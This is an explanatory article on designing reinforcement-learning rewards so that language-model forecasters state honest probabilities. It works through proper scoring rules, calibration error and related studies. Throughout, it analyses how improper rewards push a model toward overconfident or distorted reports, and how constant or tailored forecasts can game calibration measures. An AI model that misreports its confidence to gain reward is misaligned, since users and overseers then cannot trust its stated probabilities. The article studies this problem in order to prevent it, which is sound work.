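# Reward signals that make AI forecasters report honest probabilities instead of chasing hit rates

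## Beliefs, reports and rewards: what the reader needs first

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 5% chance that a bill passes. Developers can train a language model to make such forecasts by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The probabilities the model learns to state therefore depend on what the score rewards.

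A *correctness reward* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's information makes some event 70% likely. Any report above 50% counts as predicting the event, so the model receives 1 in seven cases out of ten whether it reports 51%, 99% or the 70% that a user would want to hear. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe this reward as a standard choice for training reasoning models, the language models that write out their thinking before they answer. They point out that it gives a lucky guess as much as a confident right answer.

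### Honesty, calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's *belief* is the probability that its information supports, as far as it can interpret that information. Its *report* is the probability it states, and the report is *honest* when it equals the belief. The term "belief" distinguishes the first probability from the second and doesn't imply any view about whether language models have minds.

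Whether a forecast is honest does not depend on the outcome. In *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, Murphy (1993) used "consistency" for the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast, and "quality" for the match between forecasts and observations. Quality has several measures, which can give conflicting results.

The *hit rate*, or accuracy, is the share of forecasts whose favoured outcome occurred. It ignores most of the information in a probability forecast. In *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of course notes, Zhang and Ding imagine two people betting at even odds on events that each have a 60% chance. One of them knows this, while the other, Jean, always thinks the chance is 100%. Both bet "yes" every time and win equally often, so we can't tell from their wins which of them understands the events, however many rounds they play.

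A forecaster has good *calibration* if the events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. The usual summary is the *calibration error* (ECE), which is computed by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and observed frequency, with more weight on fuller bins. An honest forecaster can still have a large calibration error. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when the forecast was under 20%, which is about right, but on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasters may have believed every number they gave, but they were overconfident at the top of the scale, which Brier advised adjusting.

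A forecaster can also be calibrated without being honest or very useful. Another of Brier's examples has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell when it would rain. They would also have been dishonest if the forecaster had seen dark clouds on some mornings and thought rain more likely then. The constant forecast lacks *discrimination*, which is how well the reports separate events that happen from events that do not. On Brier's penalty scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the constant 30% scores 0.42 and the actual forecasts score 0.19.

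A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher report than a randomly chosen event that did not. A value of 1 means the reports separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they don't help distinguish them.

Damani and colleagues used a correctness reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but when the researchers then asked the model for its confidence in each answer, the AUROC was 0.50, which means no discrimination, and the calibration error was 0.37. A model that said 100% every time would get the same figures, since its confidence would exceed its 63% hit rate by 37 points. The base model's calibration error was 0.53, so training reduced the error on these questions. On six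 other datasets, the average error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model stated no confidence during training, so the correctness reward neither rewarded nor penalized inflated confidence.

### How reinforcement learning changes what a model says

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its weights determine. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, and reinforcement learning uses that variation. The model samples several answers, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers slightly more probable and those of low-scoring answers slightly less. Over thousands of questions, these updates move the model towards a higher average reward, and the model doesn't need to know the scoring rule for this to happen.

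A raw score needs a baseline because a 1 means less on an easy question than on a hard one. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an additional copy of the model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Group Relative Policy Optimization (*GRPO*), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need this copy. It samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and three answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer counts +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes this form of the method, while the version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also divides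 each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Now suppose the group consists of eight different forecasts of a single event, all scored against the same outcome. If all eight are above 50%, a correctness reward gives them the same score. Every difference from the average is then zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the forecasts are near 51% or near 99%.

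### Rewards with a single best report

The remedy is a reward that depends on the stated number. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for a report and an outcome whose expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. Write p for the belief and r for the report, and let S(r, 1) be the reward if the event happens and S(r, 0) the reward if it does not. The rule is proper if, for every p and every r,

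p · S(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S(p, 0) ≥ p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The left side is the expected reward for stating the belief, and the right side is the expected reward for stating r instead. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when r = p, so any other report has a lower expected reward.

Two strictly proper rules come up again and again. With y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, they are:

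Brier reward = −(r − y)²

Log reward = log r if the event happens, log(1 − r) if it does not

Both rewards are zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use this sign convention in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most of the more recent literature uses penalties, where lower is better. The *Brier loss* is the Brier reward without its minus sign. Brier's own score adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which makes it twice the Brier loss, so his 0.42 is a Brier loss of 0.21.

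For a belief of 70%, the expected rewards (with natural logarithms) come out as follows.

| Report | Correctness reward | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.70 | −0.246 | −0.685 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.294 | −1.389 |

The expected reward in the Brier column equals −p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and the report can't change it. The second is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = p.

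The correctness column passes the test for a proper rule, because an honest report earns 0.70 and no other report earns more. Gneiting and Raftery list this reward as the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. Wang and Yu (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, that it elicits only which outcome the forecaster thinks most likely. A buyer who wants probabilities needs a strictly proper rule.

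### From paying weathermen to fitting models

The theory began with a concern that forecasters might game their scores. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a verification scheme that gave them no reason to start "playing the system" and state something other than what they expected. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, gave the general condition in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a customer who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payment had, first of all, to get the weatherman to state his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted him to run any experiments the customer would have thought worth their cost. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the customer's business, with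 a side bet on the weather.

In 1971, Leonard Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery published a characterisation of the proper scoring rules for outcomes of any kind, including yes-or-no events such as rain and quantities such as temperature.

The last word of their title, "estimation", matters most for machine learning. A statistician can take a model with adjustable parameters, score its forecasts on data with a strictly proper rule, and keep the parameters with the best average score. With enough data and a model of the right form, this recovers the true parameters. Training a language model on a scoring rule is more like this procedure, which doesn't require a forecaster who holds beliefs or wants to be paid, than like hiring McCarthy's weatherman.

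### Two meanings of "incentive"

The sentence "this reward gives the forecaster an incentive to be honest" can therefore mean two different things. The weatherman's belief is already fixed when he reports. He knows the payment rule, works out which report has the highest expected payment, and states it, so the rule affects only the step from belief to report. A model in training doesn't have to work this out, because the update strengthens whatever scored well. The update acts on every step from the question to the reported number, so it can change how the model interprets its information as well as what it reports. A model that misjudges an event gets the same reward as one that judges it well but misreports, if both give the same number, because the reward depends only on the report and the outcome.

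The weatherman's arithmetic still applies, with frequencies in place of his beliefs. Suppose a model says 90% on a large batch of questions where, given its information, the event happens 70% of the time. When the event happens, raising the report would increase the Brier reward at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. When it doesn't, raising the report would reduce the reward at a rate of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The average rate is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = −0.40, so a slightly lower report would earn more on average. At a report of 70%, the two effects cancel because 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 1.4 both equal 0.42.

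Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result, stated here in terms of rewards. Let X be the information available and Y the outcome. A rule is strictly proper exactly when the average reward over all cases is highest only for a forecaster whose report, for each X, is the true probability of Y given that X. The theorem doesn't assume that anyone chooses the report, so it covers a training run as well as a person. A model at that maximum would be honest and, on questions like those in training, also calibrated, whereas the weatherman's contract guarantees only honesty.

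The guarantee that these rewards favor honest probabilities assumes that there is a true chance given the information available. Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that the answer is right is either 0 or 1, and the uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. A "70% chance" then has to mean that the answer is right in 70% of the cases the model cannot tell apart from this one. That is easy enough to accept for trivia questions, but for a one-off event such as a particular election, the set of indistinguishable cases is partly hypothetical. The guarantee also covers only the mix of questions used in training.

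The other assumption is that the forecaster maximises expected reward. A risk-averse person may not do this. A training run may also fall short because it sees a limited number of questions, the model cannot represent the best policy, or the updates stop early. Strict propriety determines where the maximum lies but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The updates must also follow the average of the reward the designer specified, and ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make them follow something else.

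## Working out which report a reward pays best

A designer can check on paper, before any training, whether a reward favours honest reports. The designer picks a belief p, writes the expected reward as a function of the report r, and finds the r that maximizes it. If that r equals p, an honest report earns the highest expected reward at that belief. The designer then has to repeat the calculation for other beliefs, because a bad reward can also favour honesty at a few of them.

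The table below applies the test to five rewards for a forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely. Minus absolute error is −|r − y|, where r is the report and y is the outcome. Signed confidence adds the forecaster's confidence in its favoured outcome if that outcome occurs and subtracts it otherwise. A report of 50% counts here as a forecast that the event will happen.

| Report | Correctness | Minus absolute error | Signed confidence | Brier | Log |
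|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.28 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Only the Brier and log columns peak at 70%, the honest report. Absolute error resembles the Brier reward, but it scores the bold guess 0.12 higher than the honest report.

A quicker check covers all beliefs at once if the reward changes smoothly with the report. Raising an honest report slightly gains reward if the event happens and loses it if not, and these gains and losses must balance on average, as they do for the Brier reward. At 70%, the rates of gain and loss must therefore be in the ratio 3 to 7. The log reward passes, with rates of 1.43 and 3.33. Absolute error has rates of 1 and 1, which balance only at 50%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning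 for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this balance in a theorem about rewards for stated confidence. A reward is proper if the balance holds at every report and a higher report never lowers the reward when the event happens or raises it when it doesn't.

### Rewards that favour certainty

With a belief of 70%, the expected reward for a report r is −0.7 + 0.4r under minus absolute error, and 0.4r under signed confidence for reports of 50% or more. Both rise in a straight line with r, so the best report is 100%. For a general belief p the slope is 2p − 1, so even a belief of 51% makes 100% the best report. A bettor who maximises expected money faces a similar straight line and stakes everything. Testing absolute error only at beliefs of 0%, 50% and 100% would not reveal the problem, because honest reports are best at 0% and 100%, and every report has the same expected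 reward at 50%.

The correctness reward gives reports of 51% and 100% the same score, but only if the model writes its probability as a number. Some systems instead infer the probability from how likely the model is to give an answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" in a share r of its samples, and each sample scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For an event with a 70% chance, the average score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r. Answering "yes" 70% of the time scores 0.58 and answering "yes" every time scores 0.70, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, expect a correctness reward to cause overconfidence in this kind of setting, where the model samples an option from its own predicted distribution.

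Measurements on mathematics problems fit that expectation. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO and a correctness reward. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but the trained model solved 42.5% of the problems.

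### Powers, weights and bonuses

Squaring the error makes the Brier reward honest, and other powers do not. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, derive the best report for any power α above 1, as a step in analysing forecasts of quantities:

best report = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(α − 1)))

If the penalty is the error raised to a power, a model that believes an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 84% when the power is 1.5 and 60% when it is 3. So a designer who cubes the error to punish large misses more heavily will train the model to report probabilities too close to 50%.

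Brehmer and Gneiting also give a repair, in which the scorer converts the stated probability into the best report for that belief before scoring it. With a power of 3, a forecaster who states 70% is scored on the cubed error of 60%. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, because the scorer already makes the adjustment. This works for every power above 1, since each belief has its own best report. It largely fails for absolute error, where all beliefs above 50% share the best report of 100%, so the conversion yields only the correctness reward.

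Weighting rewards by outcome is an easier mistake to make. If a designer who cares most about rare events multiplies the Brier reward by 10 whenever the event happens, the best report for a forecaster who believes the probability is p becomes 10p / (10p + 1 − p). A forecaster who believes 5% should then say 34%. Brehmer and Gneiting show the same for probability densities, where a weight that depends on the outcome shifts the best forecast towards the heavily weighted outcomes. The best report stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome, because the report can't change that amount.

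Skill scores can also reward misreporting. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, and that divisor usually depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. However, Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier version, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

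A bonus for scores that pass a threshold can be much worse. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, advises making a weather forecaster's bonus proportional to the Brier score, and says a threshold would spoil the incentive. If a forecaster receives a payment of 1 whenever the Brier loss on an event is below 0.05, an honest report of 70% never earns it, because the loss is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A report of 78% has a loss of 0.048 if the event happens, so the forecaster is paid 70% of the time.

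### Calibration error as a reward

If a designer rewards low calibration error, the best report depends on the batch of forecasts over which the error is measured. For a single forecast, calibration error is the gap between the report and the outcome. This is absolute error again, so the best report is 0% or 100%. In a large batch, an easy way to get a low error is to give the same forecast every time, like the 30% in Brier's example.

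*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses 965 test questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Without reading the questions, a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204, and one who always said "no" would be right 71.5% of the time.

Assuming that the forecaster knows the rate in advance makes little difference. The share in the training questions was 27.0%, and a constant forecast of 27% would have had a calibration error of only 0.015 on the test questions, compared with 0.043 for the best-calibrated model that Turtel and colleagues trained. The constant forecast does worse on Brier loss, where even their untrained model beat it with a score of 0.186.

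The Brier loss also rises when a forecaster discards knowledge. Suppose half the events have a 90% chance, the other half have a 50% chance, and the forecaster knows which are which but always says 70%. These reports are calibrated, but their average Brier loss is 0.21. Honest reports would also be calibrated, with an average loss of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Calibration error is close to zero for both sets of reports in a large sample, and in a small one it tends to be lower for the constant 70%.

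Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove a strong version of this in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Under the calibration measures in use before their work, replacing every forecast in any list with the list's average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. Binned calibration error, for example, adds up the absolute difference in each bin between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened. A constant forecast puts everything in one bin, so forecasts that were too high cancel those that were too low.

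In their example, the true chances vary between one third and two thirds, and the honest forecaster states each one exactly. No two reports are the same, so without binning, the observed frequency for each report is 0 or 1, and the honest forecaster's calibration error is at least 1/3. Someone who always says 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Wider bins help the honest forecaster, but someone who always reports the average of the honest forecasts still never does worse.

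*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites earlier findings that forecasters who make a series of predictions can also lower their calibration error by tailoring new predictions to past results. For instance, if it rained on only six of the ten days to which a forecaster gave 70%, giving 70% to a day when rain is nearly certain would probably bring the share of rainy days closer to 70%.

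Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure without these faults. They draw a random boundary between 0 and 1 and split the forecasts into those below it and those above it. In each group, they add up the differences between report and outcome and square the total. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all boundaries. If the outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's expected squared total in a group is the sum of p(1 − p) over its events, where p is each event's probability. Moving events between groups therefore doesn't change the expected sum of the two squares, so the forecaster gains nothing by bunching reports together. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) constructs truthful measures for events with more than two outcomes.

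This repaired measure is still a weak training reward in large batches. If each of n events is equally likely to be a 90% or a 50% event, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.17/n, and that of a forecaster who always reports 70% is 0.21/n. With 1,000 events, the two differ by only 0.00004, while their average Brier losses differ by 0.04. With one event, the measure is the Brier loss, so a designer who wants to reward individual forecasts may as well use the Brier loss from the start.

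### Comparing confidence with a group's success rate

Ma and colleagues try to make the target for confidence less noisy. Their model writes a solution and then states its confidence that the solution is right. GRPO samples eight solutions, and the confidence reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the group's success rate and the solution's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This reward trains only the confidence statement, while a correctness reward trains the solution.

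The argument for averaging is that it gives the confidence a steadier target. If each solution has an independent 70% chance of being right, a single result has a variance of 0.21, and the average of eight has a variance of 0.026.

To apply the paper test, suppose that the model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The report with the smallest expected absolute error is the median of the target. If the target were the group's success rate alone, the median would be six right out of eight, so the best report would be 75%, which is fairly close to honest and would approach 70% with more samples. If the group's success rate is exactly 70%, the halfway target is 85% for a right solution and 35% for a wrong one. Right solutions are more common, so the best report is 85%. In practice, the success rate of eight samples varies by chance, which lowers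 the best report to 81%. Tan and colleagues note that this reward does not satisfy proper scoring.

It still did well in the experiments. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.128 with the halfway target, 0.209 with the group's rate alone and 0.138 with the solution's own result alone. The last version is plain absolute error, which favors reports of 0% or 100%, so its low calibration error is surprising. One explanation is that the model could often tell whether it had solved a problem, since improper rewards do less damage when honest beliefs are already near 0% or 100%. If the model judged 86% of its solutions correctly and always reported 0% or 100%, its calibration error would be 0.14.

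Ma and colleagues did not test their method on forecasts of real events. Eight solutions to an equation can fail separately, but eight forecasts of an election share one result. If all eight predict that the same candidate will win, the success rate is 1 or 0. The halfway target is then also 1 or 0, and the reward is ordinary absolute error, so a forecaster who believes the candidate has a 70% chance of winning does best by reporting 100%. Averaging removes no noise in this case because the variance argument applies only to independent results.

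If the samples disagree, using the success rate alone as the target trains the model to estimate how far its own samples agree, which is only loosely related to the chance of the event. Suppose six forecasts say "yes" and two say "no". The success rate is 75% if the event happens and 25% if it doesn't. The best confidence for a "yes" forecast is then 75%, whether the model believes the event is 55% or 95% likely.

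Squaring the gap fixes the unanimous case by turning the reward into the Brier reward, but it doesn't fix the six-to-two split. With a belief of 70%, the average target in that split is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, so the best report would be 60%. For shared outcomes, the designer should drop the group average and score each forecast against the event.

### The curve behind every proper reward

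The paper test can reject a reward, but it doesn't tell a designer how to build one that passes. McCarthy and Savage found the general answer, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version: a reward is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. (Their theorem sets aside some irregular rules with infinite rewards.)

Draw a horizontal axis for probability, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and a bowl-shaped curve G above it. When the forecaster reports r, find the point on the curve at r and draw the tangent there, the straight line that touches the curve without crossing it. Extend the line to both edges of the picture. Its height at the right edge is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the reward if it doesn't. In symbols, with G′ for the slope:

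S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) · G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r · G′(r)

A forecaster with belief p expects to receive the right-edge height with probability p and the left-edge height otherwise, so the expected reward is the line's height at p. Because the curve is convex, no tangent rises above it, and the tangent drawn at p touches it there. The best report is therefore p, with an expected reward of G(p). If the curve has no straight stretches, no other tangent touches the curve at p, so the rule is strictly proper.

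Conversely, every proper reward comes from a convex curve, as Wang and Yu show in a short proof. Under any reward, each report has two possible payouts, and joining them gives a straight line across the picture. The most a forecaster can expect to earn at each belief is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. If the reward is proper, the line for report p must touch that edge at p, so the edge is the curve that the reward comes from.

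For the Brier reward, the curve is G(p) = p² − p, a bowl that is 0 at both edges and −0.25 in the middle. Its slope is 2p − 1. Substituting gives

S(r, 1) = r² − r + (1 − r)(2r − 1) = −(1 − r)²

S(r, 0) = r² − r − r(2r − 1) = −r²

which is the Brier reward. At a report of 70%, the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4, so the tangent reaches −0.09 at the right edge and −0.49 at the left.

The curve for the correctness reward is a V made of two straight lines that meet at 50%. All reports above 50% earn the same reward because they share the right-hand line. Practical decisions produce similar shapes. In an example from Wang and Yu, riding across campus is worth 4 in any weather, while walking is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is better when the chance of snow is below 75%. A forecaster who receives the value of the resulting choice has no reason to lie, but also has no reason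 to distinguish a 10% chance of snow from a 60% one, since both lead to walking.

A reward can fail to favor honesty even if honest forecasters' average rewards form a convex curve. Brehmer and Gneiting use minus absolute error as a warning. Under this reward, an honest forecaster earns −2p(1 − p) on average, which is convex and twice the Brier curve. The line for a report of 70% runs from −0.7 at a belief of 0% to −0.3 at a belief of 100%. It crosses the curve instead of touching it, and lies above it between 50% and 70%. A forecaster who believes 60% would earn −0.48 on average by reporting 60% and −0.46 by reporting 70%.

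Under a proper reward, a forecaster who believes p but reports r should expect to lose an amount equal to the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at r. For the Brier curve, this gap is the (r − p)² penalty again, so a ten-point misreport lowers the expected reward by 0.01 anywhere on the scale. MacKay shows that for small misreports the loss is roughly half the curve's second derivative times the squared difference between report and belief. A designer can therefore penalize misreports more heavily in some range of probabilities by choosing a curve that bends more sharply there, while keeping honest reports optimal.

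## Choosing among the scoring rules that reward honesty

Under every strictly proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability, so working out the best report on paper doesn't help a designer choose between the rules. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong probability and where on the probability scale the penalty is largest. This affects which mistakes training corrects first and whether a few surprising events dominate the updates.

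### Where each rule is strict

The *weight* of a rule at a probability c, written w(c), is the second derivative of its curve G there, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that if a forecaster has belief p and reports r, raising r slightly changes the expected loss at the rate

(r − p) · w(r)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports c, its expected reward changes with c at a rate of (p − c) times a weight. The factor p − c is the same for every proper rule and is zero when the report is honest. The weight determines how strongly the reward pushes the report back towards the belief. For the Brier reward, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log reward, it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a report of 50% and about 101 at 1%.

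The weight can also be understood in terms of decisions. A user might take a precaution whenever the report exceeds 20%, which makes sense if a needless precaution causes a loss of 0.2 and a missing one causes a loss of 0.8. Raising the report from 10% to 15% makes no difference to this user, but raising it to 25% does. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that Schervish published in 1989. The theorem shows that, apart from some technical exceptions, the loss under a proper rule is the sum of the losses of many such users, one for each threshold c, weighted by w(c). The Brier loss gives all users equal weight, while the correctness reward gives weight only to the user with a threshold of 50%. A rule is strictly proper if every stretch of the scale has some weight.

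A designer can therefore choose the weights first and derive the rule from them:

loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) · w(c) dc, from r to 1

loss if it does not = ∫ c · w(c) dc, from 0 to r

Buja and colleagues introduced the *beta family* of rules in 2005. Its weights are proportional to c^(α − 1) · (1 − c)^(β − 1), where the designer sets α and β. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), these rules are strictly proper whenever both parameters are positive. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier rule, up to a constant factor, and the log rule is the limit as both approach 0. If both exceed 1, the weight peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), which is 12.5% for Beta(2,8) and 50% for Beta(8,8).

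The *spherical* rule divides the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). Its weight is somewhat higher in the middle of the scale than at the ends. The table compares the five rules, scaled so that each rule's weight at 50% is 1.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.35 | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 | 2.4 | almost 0 |
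| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 12 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |

Beta(8,8) has about 97% of its weight between 25% and 75%, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by distinguishing a 5% chance from a 10% chance. Beta(2,8) has 98% of its weight below 50%, but the weight falls to zero at 0%, so it suits events with a chance of around 10% better than one-in-a-thousand events.

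An asymmetric weight function emphasises unlikely events without giving forecasters a reason to report dishonestly, whereas multiplying the reward whenever the event happens does give them one. For example, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, Beta(2,8) gives a penalty of 0.8 for a report of 0% when the event happens and 0.2 for a report of 100% when it doesn't.

### What a confident mistake costs

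The Brier and log rules differ most when a forecaster calls an event very unlikely and it happens.

| Report for an event that happens | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, having forecast it at 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 0.018 to the Brier loss but 2.30 to the log loss. Each further division of the forecast by ten adds another 2.30 to the log loss. The Brier, spherical and beta rewards are *bounded*, which means that the penalty for a single forecast can't exceed a fixed amount. The log reward has no such limit.

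Giving a lower probability also reduces the forecaster's loss when the event doesn't happen, so expected loss is a better guide to the incentive. Suppose the event has a 1% chance and the forecaster says 0.1%. This misreport raises expected loss by 0.00008 under the Brier rule and 0.014 under the log rule. Saying 40% when the chance is 50% raises it by 0.01 under Brier and 0.020 under log. The expected Brier penalty is therefore about 120 times smaller for the tenfold error than for the ten-point error, while the expected log penalties are similar.

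Whether this strictness is desirable depends on what the forecasts are for, as Zhang and Ding note. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the log rule's implication that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He also thought that reporting zero for something extremely improbable should not be unforgivable. The objection is reasonable for ordinary news questions, but less so for a reactor accident, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand may determine whether a precaution is worth its cost.

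An infinite loss can also make a comparison useless. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. But the agency's average log loss was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin. A single forecast that gives zero probability to what then happens is enough to make the average infinite. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, prefers bounded scores for an app that trains people to forecast, partly because someone who can't recover from one terrible score may stop trying.

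The log rule's large losses can disrupt a language model's training. Suppose a model samples two forecasts for an event, 5% and 0.1%, and the event happens. Their log rewards differ by 3.9, which is 21 times the difference between the rewards for forecasts of 60% and 50%. Under the Brier rule, the two differences are nearly equal, at 0.096 and 0.090. A few events that happen despite very low forecasts can therefore account for much of a log-reward update, and which of these events happen is partly luck.

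In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the log reward. Mantic suggests the same explanation, that a bounded reward makes the updates less variable, but gives no figures for the comparison. It trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward and tested it with a rescaled log score, on which always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, so training on the Brier reward can also improve log scores.

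### Clipping extreme reports

Developers usually make the log reward finite by *clipping*. Before scoring, Turtel and colleagues raise any report below 0.1% to 0.1% and lower any report above 99.9% to 99.9%. The worst possible log reward is then log 0.001, or about −6.9. They give −8 to an answer with no readable probability, so that it scores worse than any forecast.

If the belief lies between 0.1% and 99.9%, only the honest report maximizes the expected reward. If the belief is 0.02%, every report from 0% to 0.1% earns the same reward. The clipped rule is therefore proper, but it isn't strictly proper at the ends of the scale, so it can't teach a model to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

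Clipping also weakens the correction for overconfidence. If an event has a 2% chance, a forecaster who says 0% expects to lose only 0.04 more than an honest one under the clipped rule, but infinitely more under the unclipped rule. And if all eight sampled forecasts are below 0.1%, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the event, even if it happens.

A slightly different version of the floor causes a bigger problem. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that raises only the actual outcome's probability, to at least 0.1%, and proves that it is not proper. A forecaster who says 0% loses 6.9 if the event happens, the same as one who says 0.1%, but loses nothing if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.2%, its expected reward is −0.0138 for reporting 0% and −0.0144 for reporting honestly. The proof uses beliefs below the floor,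 but the same arithmetic makes 0% the best report for any belief up to about 0.27%.

The amounts are tiny for a yes-or-no question, but on a question with many unlikely options the forecaster can round down several small probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, clipping the report itself before scoring avoids the problem. The Brier reward needs no floor, as Ye and colleagues point out, because it is finite and strictly proper for all probabilities from 0 to 1.

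### One model trained under five rules

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) rewards, keeping the starting model, data and training settings the same. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether the United States would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability for an event 7 to 90 days ahead.

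Each run used 7,076 training questions and lasted 200 steps, with eight sampled forecasts per question. The runs used GRPO but omitted standard-deviation normalisation, which can distort a proper reward. The researchers then sampled five forecasts from each model on each of 965 held-out questions and scored them all.

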